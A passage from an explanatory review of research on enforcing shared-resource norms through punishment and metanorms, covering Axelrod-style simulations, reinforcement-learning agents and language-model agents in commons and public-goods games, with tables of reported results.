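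Prietula and Conway repeated this game, measuring boldness from 0 to 7 and counting a norm as established only if average boldness was below 3.5. Metanorms lowered boldness and raised vengefulness, but neither group's average boldness fell below 3.5, and the strong group defected significantly more than the weak one. They concluded that metanorms fail when strong and weak groups are involved.

The result changed when vengefulness and metavengefulness could evolve separately. The weak group's average boldness fell to 1.61, while the strong group's did not change. Strong players became more vengeful towards weak defectors but did little to punish bystanders in their own group. Prietula and Conway call the outcome a norm against others defecting and describe the strong group's dominance as complete. They also present the outcome as more efficient enforcement, which is true if the aim is to restrain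 the weak. By the standard of fair shares, it is the worst outcome they describe, because only the weak group holds back.

When Prietula and Conway prevented alliances within the groups, both groups could develop a norm, with few defections overall, though they give no figures for these runs. This suggests that much of the trouble came from members not punishing defectors in their own group. A village with two rival clans might therefore get fairer results by holding each clan responsible for its own members' cows.

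### Punishing people who followed the rule

In public-goods experiments, antisocial punishment usually means punishing people who gave more to the group than the punisher did. It is common enough in experiments that leaving it out of Axelrod's game is a serious omission.

The frequency of antisocial punishment varies from place to place. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, people in Boston, Melbourne and several northern European cities cooperated profitably, while those in Athens, Istanbul and parts of the former Soviet Union cooperated less and punished contributors more. In the paper's evolutionary models, antisocial punishment evolved only if it brought some extra benefit. The paper suggests that people gain status by punishing, whoever the target is.

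Axelrod's payoffs support the same conclusion. Karin falls about 1.5 points behind the others by punishing an innocent neighbour, just as she does by punishing a bystander. Punishing the innocent neighbour would therefore benefit her only if it raised her status or made others fear her, and that was worth more to her than the lost points.

Modellers often leave out antisocial punishment, in which players punish cooperators. Some modellers extended the standard theory of optional public-goods games, the kind Sigmund and colleagues used, to include every punishment strategy. In the extended theory, punishment no longer increased cooperation.

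A metanorm could protect innocent people if it also penalized wrongful punishment, as second-order punishment sometimes did in the laboratory. But Axelrod's metanorm penalizes people only for punishing too little. Suppose Jonas isn't sure whether Ida added a cow. If she did and he says nothing, he can expect to lose 81 points if each neighbour has an even chance of noticing his silence. If he punishes her, he loses 2 points whether she is guilty or not. So he does better to punish her even if he thinks there is only a 3 percent chance that she did it. People who joined in denunciations under communist governments, another of Axelrod's examples, may have reasoned similarly.

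Prietula and Conway suggest that later models could include collective sanctions, which punish a whole group for one member's offence. Such sanctions would give clan members a reason to restrain each other, but they would also punish people who had done nothing wrong.

### Replacing an unfair rule

If metanorms can sustain both fair and unfair rules, fairness has to depend on what determines which rule a group adopts. Noblit and Hadfield studied whether people can replace a rule by fighting over it. Their model has two possible public goods, and followers of each punish followers of the other. It does not include metapunishment.

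A lone reformer has little chance of spreading a new rule. In a group of 20 with Axelrod's payoffs, she would lose 9 points from being punished by each of the 19 others and 2 points from punishing each of them, a total of 209 points per round. If nobody ever gives in, the rule can spread only if following it saves her more than that. How much it would help her neighbours makes no difference, because they never adopt it.

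The outcome is different if people can give in. Suppose people lose about as many points by following either rule. A neighbour who joins the reformer then has to fight the 18 who remain, and loses 198 points. He will join only if he would lose even more by fighting the reformer. In that case, the reform spreads if the reformer gains more from it over her lifetime than she loses at first. If she still loses 209 points in the first round and expects nine more rounds, the new rule has to improve her position by about 23 points per round. The benefit to the group now affects whether the reform spreads, but only because one person can hurt a neighbour more than 18 others can together.

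Noblit and Hadfield consider this condition very restrictive. It also favours some rules over others for a reason unrelated to fairness. A new rule can win this way only if following it makes people much more powerful punishers. Once the rule is established, its benefit to the group again stops mattering. Their example is a patriarchal society whose norms keep women out of public places. Those norms also keep women from gaining the skills and resources they would need to punish anyone for upholding them.

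People with little power have often changed rules by acting together, but the model leaves out such joint action. Noblit and Hadfield mention the Roman plebeians, who sought relief from debt and stronger legal rights, and foragers who join forces to restrain bullies. Suppose a group of reformers forms in a village of 20 where everyone punishes equally hard. Each remaining traditionalist does better to switch once the reformers outnumber the other traditionalists, which takes ten reformers. The ten poorer families would therefore be just enough to move the village to an equal limit if punishment were the only consideration. But each favoured family would also lose 3 units of grass by switching, which gives it an extra reason to resist.

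In Noblit and Hadfield's model, both rules affect everyone in the same way. The researchers expect conflict to produce less benign results when groups want incompatible things. For example, if men and women prefer different norms and each learn mainly from their own sex, the winning norms will probably benefit only one sex.

### Competition between groups

Many researchers who study cultural evolution think that helpful norms spread mainly because groups that have them outcompete groups that don't. A village that burns its hay may starve or lose its land to a neighbour with a better rule. Metanorms could help this process by keeping each village's rule stable long enough to affect how well the village does.

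Punishment can also cause less altruism to evolve. *Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection* models a society in which punishment is available as a means of social control, and reports that this drastically weakens selection between groups. A likely reason is that groups with many altruists no longer do much better than groups of selfish people who behave well out of fear. Punishment sometimes still raises welfare because it makes selfish people behave better, but under some conditions the loss of altruism outweighs this gain.

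Competition between groups does not reliably favor fair shares. A village that gives ten families 7 units of grass each and another ten families 1 unit each uses the same 80 units as a village that gives all twenty families 4 each. If villages compete on how well they preserve their pastures, neither has an advantage. The equal village would have an advantage only if inequality did some further damage, such as leaving the poorer families too weak to work or fight.

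### Agents that help the worst-off

Another approach is to build fairness into each agent's rewards. The RAWL·E method, from *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025), does this using Rawls's maximin principle.

Four agents forage for berries, which they can eat, carry or throw to each other. In one of two scenarios, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. A RAWL·E agent gains 0.4 points when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but did not. Woodgate and colleagues compare this to feeling happy about helping and guilty about not helping. They tested RAWL·E agents against agents without this reward and penalty. Both types received 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, and RAWL·E agents received less for finding and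 eating berries so that the extra points would not simply let them earn more.

They tested both types in 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. Well-being here is the number of days an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. These are the averages for the allotments:

| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
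| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality fell by at least half, and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about 50 percent. The differences in total berries and in the fewest berries eaten were not statistically significant, and survival increased only slightly. So the agents seem to have become fairer mostly by sharing what they had, without the group losing anything.

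Agents learned, for instance, to throw a berry when they were healthy and had berries but a neighbour was doing badly. Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 percent of the agents had adopted it. Axelrod's definition also requires punishment, but these agents reward and penalize only themselves. The setting is also easier than a shared pasture, because a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one, so the agents can't ruin the supply.

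*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used guilt in a similar way. Its framework, Cha, simulates cars that learn who should give way at a junction. If two cars both go, each loses 6 points. If only one goes, it gains 5 points, and the car that stops loses more the longer it has been waiting.

When traffic was equally heavy in both directions, the north–south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the east–west cars in the other 492. Either convention prevented collisions, but which group of drivers it favoured was down to chance. When the north–south road had 30 percent more traffic, its cars got priority. That kept average delays down but could leave some east–west cars waiting for a long time.

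Mashayekhi and colleagues then gave drivers a sense of guilt. If car *j* has lost *f*ⱼ points by waiting and car *i* has lost *f*ᵢ, car *i* subtracts

0.5 × max(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ − 4, 0)

from the value of going first. Repeated guilt eventually teaches it to give way. A wait of *d* time steps costs *d*^1.1 points, up to a maximum of 6, so a three-step wait costs about 3.3 and a four-step wait about 4.6. A car that has not waited at all therefore feels guilty only towards one that has waited at least four steps.

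This explains why the improvement was limited to a few cars. With or without guilt, 99 percent of cars waited three steps or less. Of the 650 cars that had waited six steps without guilt, 225 waited five or less with it. But the longest wait was still six steps, so by a strict reading of maximin the worst-off driver was no better off. Cars with guilt took an average of 19.98 steps to cross, compared with 24.53 under traffic signals that respond to arriving cars. Mashayekhi and colleagues did not give the average for cars without guilt, so fairness may have contributed little to the faster crossing.

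Both approaches also require agents to know how well the others are doing. On the pasture, a family might hide some of its hay to look poorer than it is.

In both simulations, every agent in the fair society had the same concern for others. A driver without guilt would never give way out of consideration but would still benefit when others did. If drivers copied whoever crossed fastest, guilt could gradually disappear. A metanorm might prevent this by giving everyone a reason to punish the inconsiderate driver, but it would also make a fair rule as hard to remove as an unfair one. Neither simulation lets agents punish each other, so neither tests guilt combined with a metanorm.

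## Reinforcement learners and agents with written norms (2017 to 2026)

Axelrod's players inherit two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. The program handles everything else, so the players don't have to find the pasture, spot an extra cow or work out how to punish its owner. Mahmoud and colleagues' learners adjust the same two numbers from experience. From 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere studied agents that start with no strategy and learn all their behavior, including how to punish, by trial and error in a simulated world.

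### Apples that regrow near other apples

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts agents on a map where they earn rewards by collecting apples. Apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. Each game lasts about 1,000 steps, and once agents have stripped an area, nothing grows there until the next game. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent loses points, but the target misses apples and the shooter loses time.

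The agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps an estimate of how much reward every action will eventually bring in a given situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random, in case something else works better. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (*r* + γ × *m* − old estimate).

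Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *m* is the highest estimate in its new situation, α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent values eating the last apple in a patch at 5. It eats the apple, receives a reward of 1, and is left on bare ground, where it values its best option at 2. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 towards 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and becomes 4.78. There are too many situations to list, so a neural network computes the estimates from what the agent sees.

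An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups did not at first. For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. Harvests recovered after about 1,500 games because agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer agents on the map to eat the apples.

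This preserved the apples without anything like a norm, since agents fired to keep competitors away from food, not to enforce a limit. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of a territory, harvested sustainably there and collected more than they did. Inequality also rose on maps where agents could shut each other out of an area.

Using the beam to enforce a limit would raise the usual problem of who will bear the loss from punishing. In the apple game of *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), a hit takes 50 points from the target and only 1 from the shooter. But an agent that learns from its own rewards will still learn to avoid that loss unless it gets something in return for punishing. *Normative Modules* (2024) names two possible incentives: a private benefit, such as getting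 rid of a competitor, or an extra reward for punishing.

### A motive to punish with the group

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used an extra reward in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents share a public record of every time one agent could have fired at another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval, so if Jonas ignored Ida's cow, the others would learn that the cow was acceptable.

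Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish what the image shows. An agent that fires gains a reward α if its classifier puts the chance of punishment at one half or more, and loses β otherwise. (This α is unrelated to the learning speed above.) An agent that doesn't fire gets neither the reward nor the loss. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

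This motive gives agents a reason to punish, as a metanorm does. In Axelrod's game, Jonas gives up 2 points to confront Ida because he can expect to lose more if he looks away. Here he only forgoes α by looking away, so he confronts her if α is worth more than the time it takes. Nobody has to punish him for silence, so Karin needs no motive to do so and the regress never starts. Unlike the threat of metapunishment, α is no smaller for well-hidden violations. The penalty β also gives some protection to people whose behaviour the group accepts, which Axelrod's metanorm does not.

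The researchers built the motive into the agents and compared groups in which every agent had it with groups in which none did. The experiments therefore do not show whether the motive would survive if agents without it could spread.

In one of their two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the group does best by agreeing on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to recognise. Agents can hit each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps. In the other game, agents must agree on which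 of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples will grow.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. In both games, groups with the motive coordinated better and earned more, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. In the berry game, they fired about as often as the other groups, so the gain came from which players they hit.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and fire at those who don't, their classifiers learn that the group approves of planting blue. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can sustain arbitrary behaviour therefore holds for these learners. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

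They also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, rewards rose sharply and then fell back. One possible explanation they give is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses the ability to predict that the group punishes it. Vengefulness drifts for a similar reason in Axelrod's game when nobody defects. Freezing the classifier preserves what it has learned, but it also fixes each agent's learned version of the rule, which is a drawback if the rule is unfair.

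Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without the motive, but not as well as those with the public record. People in a village would have to tell each other about many of the punishments they saw to be as well informed as agents with that record.

Two later results suggest that the details of the method matter. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried a version of it on two agents in a coin-collecting task. Both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the extra reward, and neither learned to collect coins. Tang and colleagues cite a different paper as their source for the method, so their version may not match the original.

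In *NormGym* (2026), standard Q-learners had to finish a task while obeying a rule they had not been told, with public sanctions to learn from. Without penalties, the two types of network tested finished the task in 100 and 98 percent of trials on a familiar map, but did both in only 7 and 9 percent. Penalties of 20 points for breaking the rule and 5 for collisions raised the rate of doing both only to 8 and 13 percent, while task completion fell to 11 and 16 percent. Ordinary learners evidently need more than a record of punishments, which may be why a dedicated classifier helps.

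Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, gave agents no choice about whether to sanction. The agents learn which job to do, and a fixed table sets how much an agent in one job must give to or take from an agent in another. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm that makes people sanction as their group does, and they point out that sanctions can then teach any behaviour.

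### Making punishment pay

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reward agents for each correct punishment. Eight agents at a time forage for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, after which each berry is worth 1 point. This delay makes it very hard for agents to learn which berry poisoned them.

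In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Other agents saw the eater change colour, and an agent that hit the eater with the beam gained a net 15 points. An agent that hit anyone else lost 20 points. The target lost 35 points in both cases. Other populations had no taboo, and a third set had two, one on the poisonous berry and one on a harmless berry. The researchers call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule" because obeying it benefits nobody directly.

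Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo, and they avoided it better with two taboos than with one. According to Köster and colleagues, the second taboo helped because chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, while agents must learn to obey each rule separately. The silly rule produced more offenders early in training, so agents got more practice at punishing and became quicker and more reliable at punishing those who ate the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with a single taboo, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79).

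The silly rule clearly raised the group's total reward in only two of ten stages of training, both fairly early. Each correct punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off, and agents also give up harmless food. The result partly resembles Galan and Izquierdo's finding that a stronger temptation made the metanorm last longer, since in both cases regular violations sustain enforcement. But berries are plentiful in this game, and the researchers decided which ones were taboo, so it doesn't test restraint over a scarce resource or how a group chooses its rules.

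The reward for punishing takes the place of a metanorm. Elster objected that somebody has to supply any extra incentive to punish, and here the offender does. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where people could take an outlaw's property without consequences. In the pasture example, whoever caught Ida could keep the extra cow. That would give neighbours a reason to accuse her falsely, but in the game only offenders change colour.

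Dasgupta and Musolesi tested how much the payment matters. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. Under direct punishment, the two players could punish each other. Under third-party punishment, agents who had not taken part judged the players. Punishing a defector also improved an agent's public reputation, and in some versions agents could use reputations to choose partners.

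| Act of punishment | Punisher | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's game | −2 | −9 |
| Köster and colleagues, rule-breaker | +15 | −35 |
| Köster's game, anyone else | −20 | −35 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, defector, lower payment | −3 | −3 |
| The same game, defector, higher payment | +2 | −3 |
| The same game, cooperator | −10 | −3 |

With the lower payment, agents did not learn to punish and cooperation never emerged, even when a good reputation could attract better partners. Cooperation emerged in every version with the higher payment. Agents learned to pick cooperators as partners almost every time, but they did not prefer punishers to non-punishers in general, much like the people in the laboratory experiments who declined to reward punishers.

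Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and having both produced the most. But total rewards were lowest with both kinds of punishment and highest with direct punishment and partner choice. Agents judging games they had not played in never quite stopped punishing cooperators, and having both kinds of punishment gave them twice as many chances to do so. Under direct punishment, agents punished many cooperators at first but learned to punish only defectors.

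Tang and colleagues found a way for punishment to work without rewarding the punisher. Each of their agents trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, and a formula then sets the punishment in proportion to the harm. If past punishment has not reduced an opponent's defections, the agent punishes less often. In their public-goods game, each of five players can contribute 1 point, which the game triples and shares equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of that point and loses 0.4, so fines of more than 0.1 from each of the other four players should be enough to deter free riding. In simulations, fines of 0.3 secured full cooperation at every level of loss to the punisher tested, while fines of 0.2 did so only when that loss was small.

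Agents cannot learn to abandon the formula to avoid the losses from punishing others, so second-order free riding cannot arise. Agents using the formula also judge an action by how much it harms them rather than by a shared rule. Under a limit that favours ten families, rich and poor herders could each see the other group's grazing as the offence.

All of these results come from small networks that learned one game from scratch. None of the researchers built in a separate penalty for failing to punish. In Vinitsky's games an agent could in principle fire at another that had failed to punish, but an agent's colour shows only what it planted or cleaned, not whom it left unpunished.

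### Three written rules

In 2023, Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt, in *Generalising Axelrod’s Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms*, took a different approach and wrote the duties down. In Axelrod's program the norm exists only as steps in the code. Theirs states three rules in a logical language that the agents can consult:

1. No member of the society may ever defect.
2. Anyone who sees a defection must punish the defector.
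3. Anyone who sees someone fail to punish a defection must punish that person.

Before acting, an agent compares two options, such as punishing Ida or not punishing her, using what-if reasoning to work out which rules each would break. If only one option breaks a rule, the agent's traits decide whether it takes that option anyway. It defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen, and neglects either duty to punish with probability 1 − *V*. If both options break a rule, it chooses the violation with the smaller loss.

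Sengupta and colleagues ran the game 100 times with 20 agents for 100 generations. Average boldness was low in every run, as Axelrod had found, but average vengefulness ranged from high to middling. They suspect this range comes from a technical limitation. Each agent makes one random choice to punish either all the defectors it has seen or none. An agent with a vengefulness of one half that sees four defectors punishes four or zero, while an agent in Axelrod's model would usually punish about two. Punishment lowers scores by the same amount on average, but luck has more influence on them, which could help lenient agents survive.

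A hundred generations are too few to show the collapse that Galan and Izquierdo found in longer runs. The agents still use a single vengefulness trait to punish both defectors and non-punishers, so the experiment does not test Axelrod's assumption that the two tendencies are linked. Separate rules would make it easy to give each duty its own trait.

The advantage of written rules is that agents can bring their boldness and vengefulness from the first experiment into a new situation. In the second scenario, people live either on a river plain, which has easy access to water but floods, or on a plateau. The government taxes plateau dwellers to compensate flood victims. A norm forbids living on the plain, and plateau dwellers must punish those who do. Sengupta and colleagues explain how agents would choose but report no outcomes. They describe this duty to punish as a metanorm, but they left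 out the third rule, so nobody punishes a plateau dweller who does nothing.

### A regulator instead of neighbours

*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman, 2025) uses a separate learning agent, the regulator, to set the rule. Five players take turns consuming up to 1,500 units each from a stock that grows logistically, with a capacity of 50,000 and a growth rate of 0.3. The regulator observes the stock, sets one consumption limit for all players and adjusts the fine for exceeding it. Its reward is the players' combined reward, so it resembles the owner who enforces the rules because he keeps the surplus.

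The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when 3,750 regrow per round, or 750 for each of the five players. If all five take the maximum from a typical starting stock of 20,000, the stock runs out in the fourth round. Even the most active regulator tested changed the rule only once every ten rounds, so it had to learn to set a good limit from the start.

Cheang and colleagues ran each setting ten times. In a late game they describe, the most active regulator kept the stock near 25,000. Total consumption under this regulator reached about 600,000 per game, roughly 80 percent of the most that could regrow in 200 rounds. It later fell by a third, which they attribute to unstable training. A regulator that acted once every 100 rounds never did as well. Heavier fines worked better than lighter ones, and letting the regulator vary the fine brought no noticeable gain.

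The program detects every violation and collects every fine at no cost, so no player has to confront another. Real herders would have to pay a warden, who would miss some violations. The five players also share a single learned strategy, so we can learn little from the experiment about villages where some people are greedier than others. The rules treat players equally only because the researchers required the regulator to set the same limit for everyone. If the regulator could set a separate limit for each player and its reward depended only on the total grass eaten, nothing in that reward would favour equal limits.

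## Language-model agents that share a resource and punish each other

Reinforcement learners such as Perolat and colleagues' apple harvesters had to learn by trial and error that overharvesting leaves nothing to eat. Language models have already learned from vast amounts of human writing, which includes plenty about greed, fairness and punishment, and probably some of the research on metanorms. A researcher can tell such a model in ordinary words that it is a herder on a shared pasture and ask what it will do.

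### How the simulations work

An ordinary program keeps track of the resource and the scores, and each agent is a language model that answers written messages. One agent, Ida, might be told that 20 families share a pasture, that each has agreed to take 5 units of grass per month, and that Jonas took 8 last month, and then be asked how much she will take. The program finds the number in her reply, subtracts everyone's harvest from the grass and adds the regrowth. In versions with punishment, she is asked in a second message whom she wants to punish.

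The agents usually all run on the same model, and playing the game does not change it. Ida and Jonas differ only because they receive different text, such as descriptions of their characters, and because the model's replies vary randomly. Ida remembers only what the program repeats to her, which may be just the last five rounds. Boldness and vengefulness are no longer numbers in the program, though researchers can write them into the character descriptions.

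Much of this research starts from GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its pasture version, shepherds decide each month how many sheep to graze. Each sheep eats 1 hectare of grass, and whatever is left doubles, up to 100 hectares. Five shepherds can graze 10 sheep each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 hectares grow back to 100. If each grazes 12, the grass falls to 80 hectares after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month the sheep eat all of it. The agents can talk between harvests, but they can't punish anyone for overgrazing or for ignoring others' overgrazing.

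Most groups failed to preserve the resource, according to the summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). Some of these failures may have come from miscalculation rather than greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a hint that gives agents the amount each can take before the resource starts to shrink. For five shepherds on a full pasture, that amount is 10 sheep each. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that the hint improved cooperation. Punishment can't do much for agents that are willing to hold back but don't know how much they can safely take.

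Since 2024, researchers have added punishment, hidden payoffs and much larger populations.

### Agents with instructions to punish

Simulations in which language-model agents can punish non-punishers appear to be rare. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the diner's dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each orders either a budget or a premium meal. Each diner prefers the premium meal, and the others pay most of its price.

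Eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, ate in two groups of four for ten rounds. The researchers took four strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model and wrote one into each agent's prompt:

- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes anyone who doesn't.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until somebody punishes it, and the budget meal from then on.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
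- A moralist orders the budget meal, punishes defectors and non-punishers, and also punishes anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher.

After each round, an agent compared its score with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent was *d* points ahead, the first agent copied its strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*), which is 95 percent for a lead of 3 points and 50 percent for a tie.

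Suppose a group has one agent of each kind, and nobody punishes the same agent twice in a round. The moralist then punishes all three of the others, including the cooperator-punisher, who let the easy-going cooperator off. These are the first-round losses from punishment if each act takes 1 point from the punisher:

| Agent | Target loses 3 | Target loses 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | 6 | 12 |
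| Easy-going cooperator | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperator-punisher | 4 | 7 |
| Moralist | 3 | 3 |

The moralist has the advantage because nobody else in the group punishes bystanders, and its own conduct is beyond reproach.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations, one for each combination of two starting populations and three penalty settings:

| Penalty | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
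|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the amounts | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators dominate |
| Punisher loses 1, target loses 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| Punisher loses 1, target loses 6 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

The stated penalties were evidently strong enough to stop the premium orders, but the penalties the model chose were not. The results provide much less evidence about the metanorm. Every starting population included moralists, so there is no comparison with punishment of defectors alone. Once nobody defects, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same and copy each other by coin toss, so chance largely determines which of them survives in a single run of eight agents.

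The agents also punished because their prompts told them to. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the model followed its assigned strategy in every ordering decision and very reliably when punishing. The simulation therefore doesn't address Axelrod's question of why anyone would bother to punish a bystander.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, told their agents the rules of a public-goods game but not how to play it. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, they first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other.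 Each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token or took away 3.

If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it.

The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows results for four of the nine model versions and for the people in the earlier experiment that the game is based on. Some of the human figures come only from the final rounds.

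| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but rarely punished anyone. It gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 69 percent of its decisions and explained that this maximized its own payoff.

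Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation, which seems right for these models. But two of the five reasoning versions ran only once, and all five are first-generation reasoning models, so I would not expect current models to show exactly the same pattern. The label "free rider" also doesn't fit o3-mini at medium reasoning, which never contributed 5 tokens or fewer and mostly contributed about half.

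High contributions also coincided with few punishments here, so the experiment does not show that punishment produced the cooperation. The agents could not enforce a metanorm, because each round had only one stage of sanctions and the program reshuffled the agents' labels every round. In the next round, the others could not recognize an agent that had not punished a free rider.

### A fishing village that votes on its rule

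Gupta and colleagues suspected that models do well in familiar games partly by recalling strategies from their training text, so they gave their agents no payoff table. Ten villagers fish in a lake with a capacity of 300. Each must eat a fixed amount every day, and they must learn from experience how much fishing the lake can sustain. Each villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, may pick one other villager to punish, and then proposes and votes on a village rule. The simulation ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish run out or any villager starves.

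The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs per condition. When the lake's growth rate was 0.6, villages running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while those running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. When the growth rate was 0.2, villages running on the larger models did better if the villagers began with altruistic principles, while those running on the smaller models collapsed early either way.

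Voting helped villages survive more than learning from successful neighbours did. In tests with three of the models, villages lasted 27 rounds on average when villagers could only vote, about 18 when they could only learn from each other's results, and 16 when they could do neither.

The role of punishment is harder to judge, because Gupta and colleagues never switched it off for the language models. They showed that cooperation fades when punishment stops, but only with simple rule-following agents. They also list the punisher's loss as zero. If the language-model runs used that value, agents gained nothing by leaving punishment to others. The villagers saw each other's effort and earnings but not who had punished whom, so they could not have punished anyone for failing to punish.

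Villagers wrote some rules about fairness, which Axelrod's players had no way to do. One DeepSeek-R1 village settled on an effort of 0.6 by round 10. By round 40, under its rule, everyone was to contribute to a common pool according to their ability. By round 50, the village had added penalties and named two villagers who needed support.

Agents seem less inclined to invent peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents drew up their own rules in 30 runs across three settings. No group proposed that agents give up something of their own to punish each other. The groups did propose penalties, but always left it to the simulation or an overseer to impose them. A separate procedure that evolved rules by selection did produce a rule for peer punishment.

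### When punishment brought no gain

Unlike the other experiments, Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the same language-model agents with and without punishment. Groups of four played a public-goods game for ten rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the punishment condition, an agent could then assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the agent punished.

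All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, in versions from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little pattern |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little pattern |
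| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every size. But among people playing the same game, it raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

The antisocial pattern is strong at 1.5 billion parameters, where contributing 10 more tokens went with about 6 more units of punishment. But it reversed in the largest model and shifted when Teo changed the wording. Teo treats it as a secondary observation that needs replication. Revenge doesn't seem to explain it, because agents that lost more to punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next.

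These results look like a contradiction of the more hopeful ones, but the experiments differ in what they compared:

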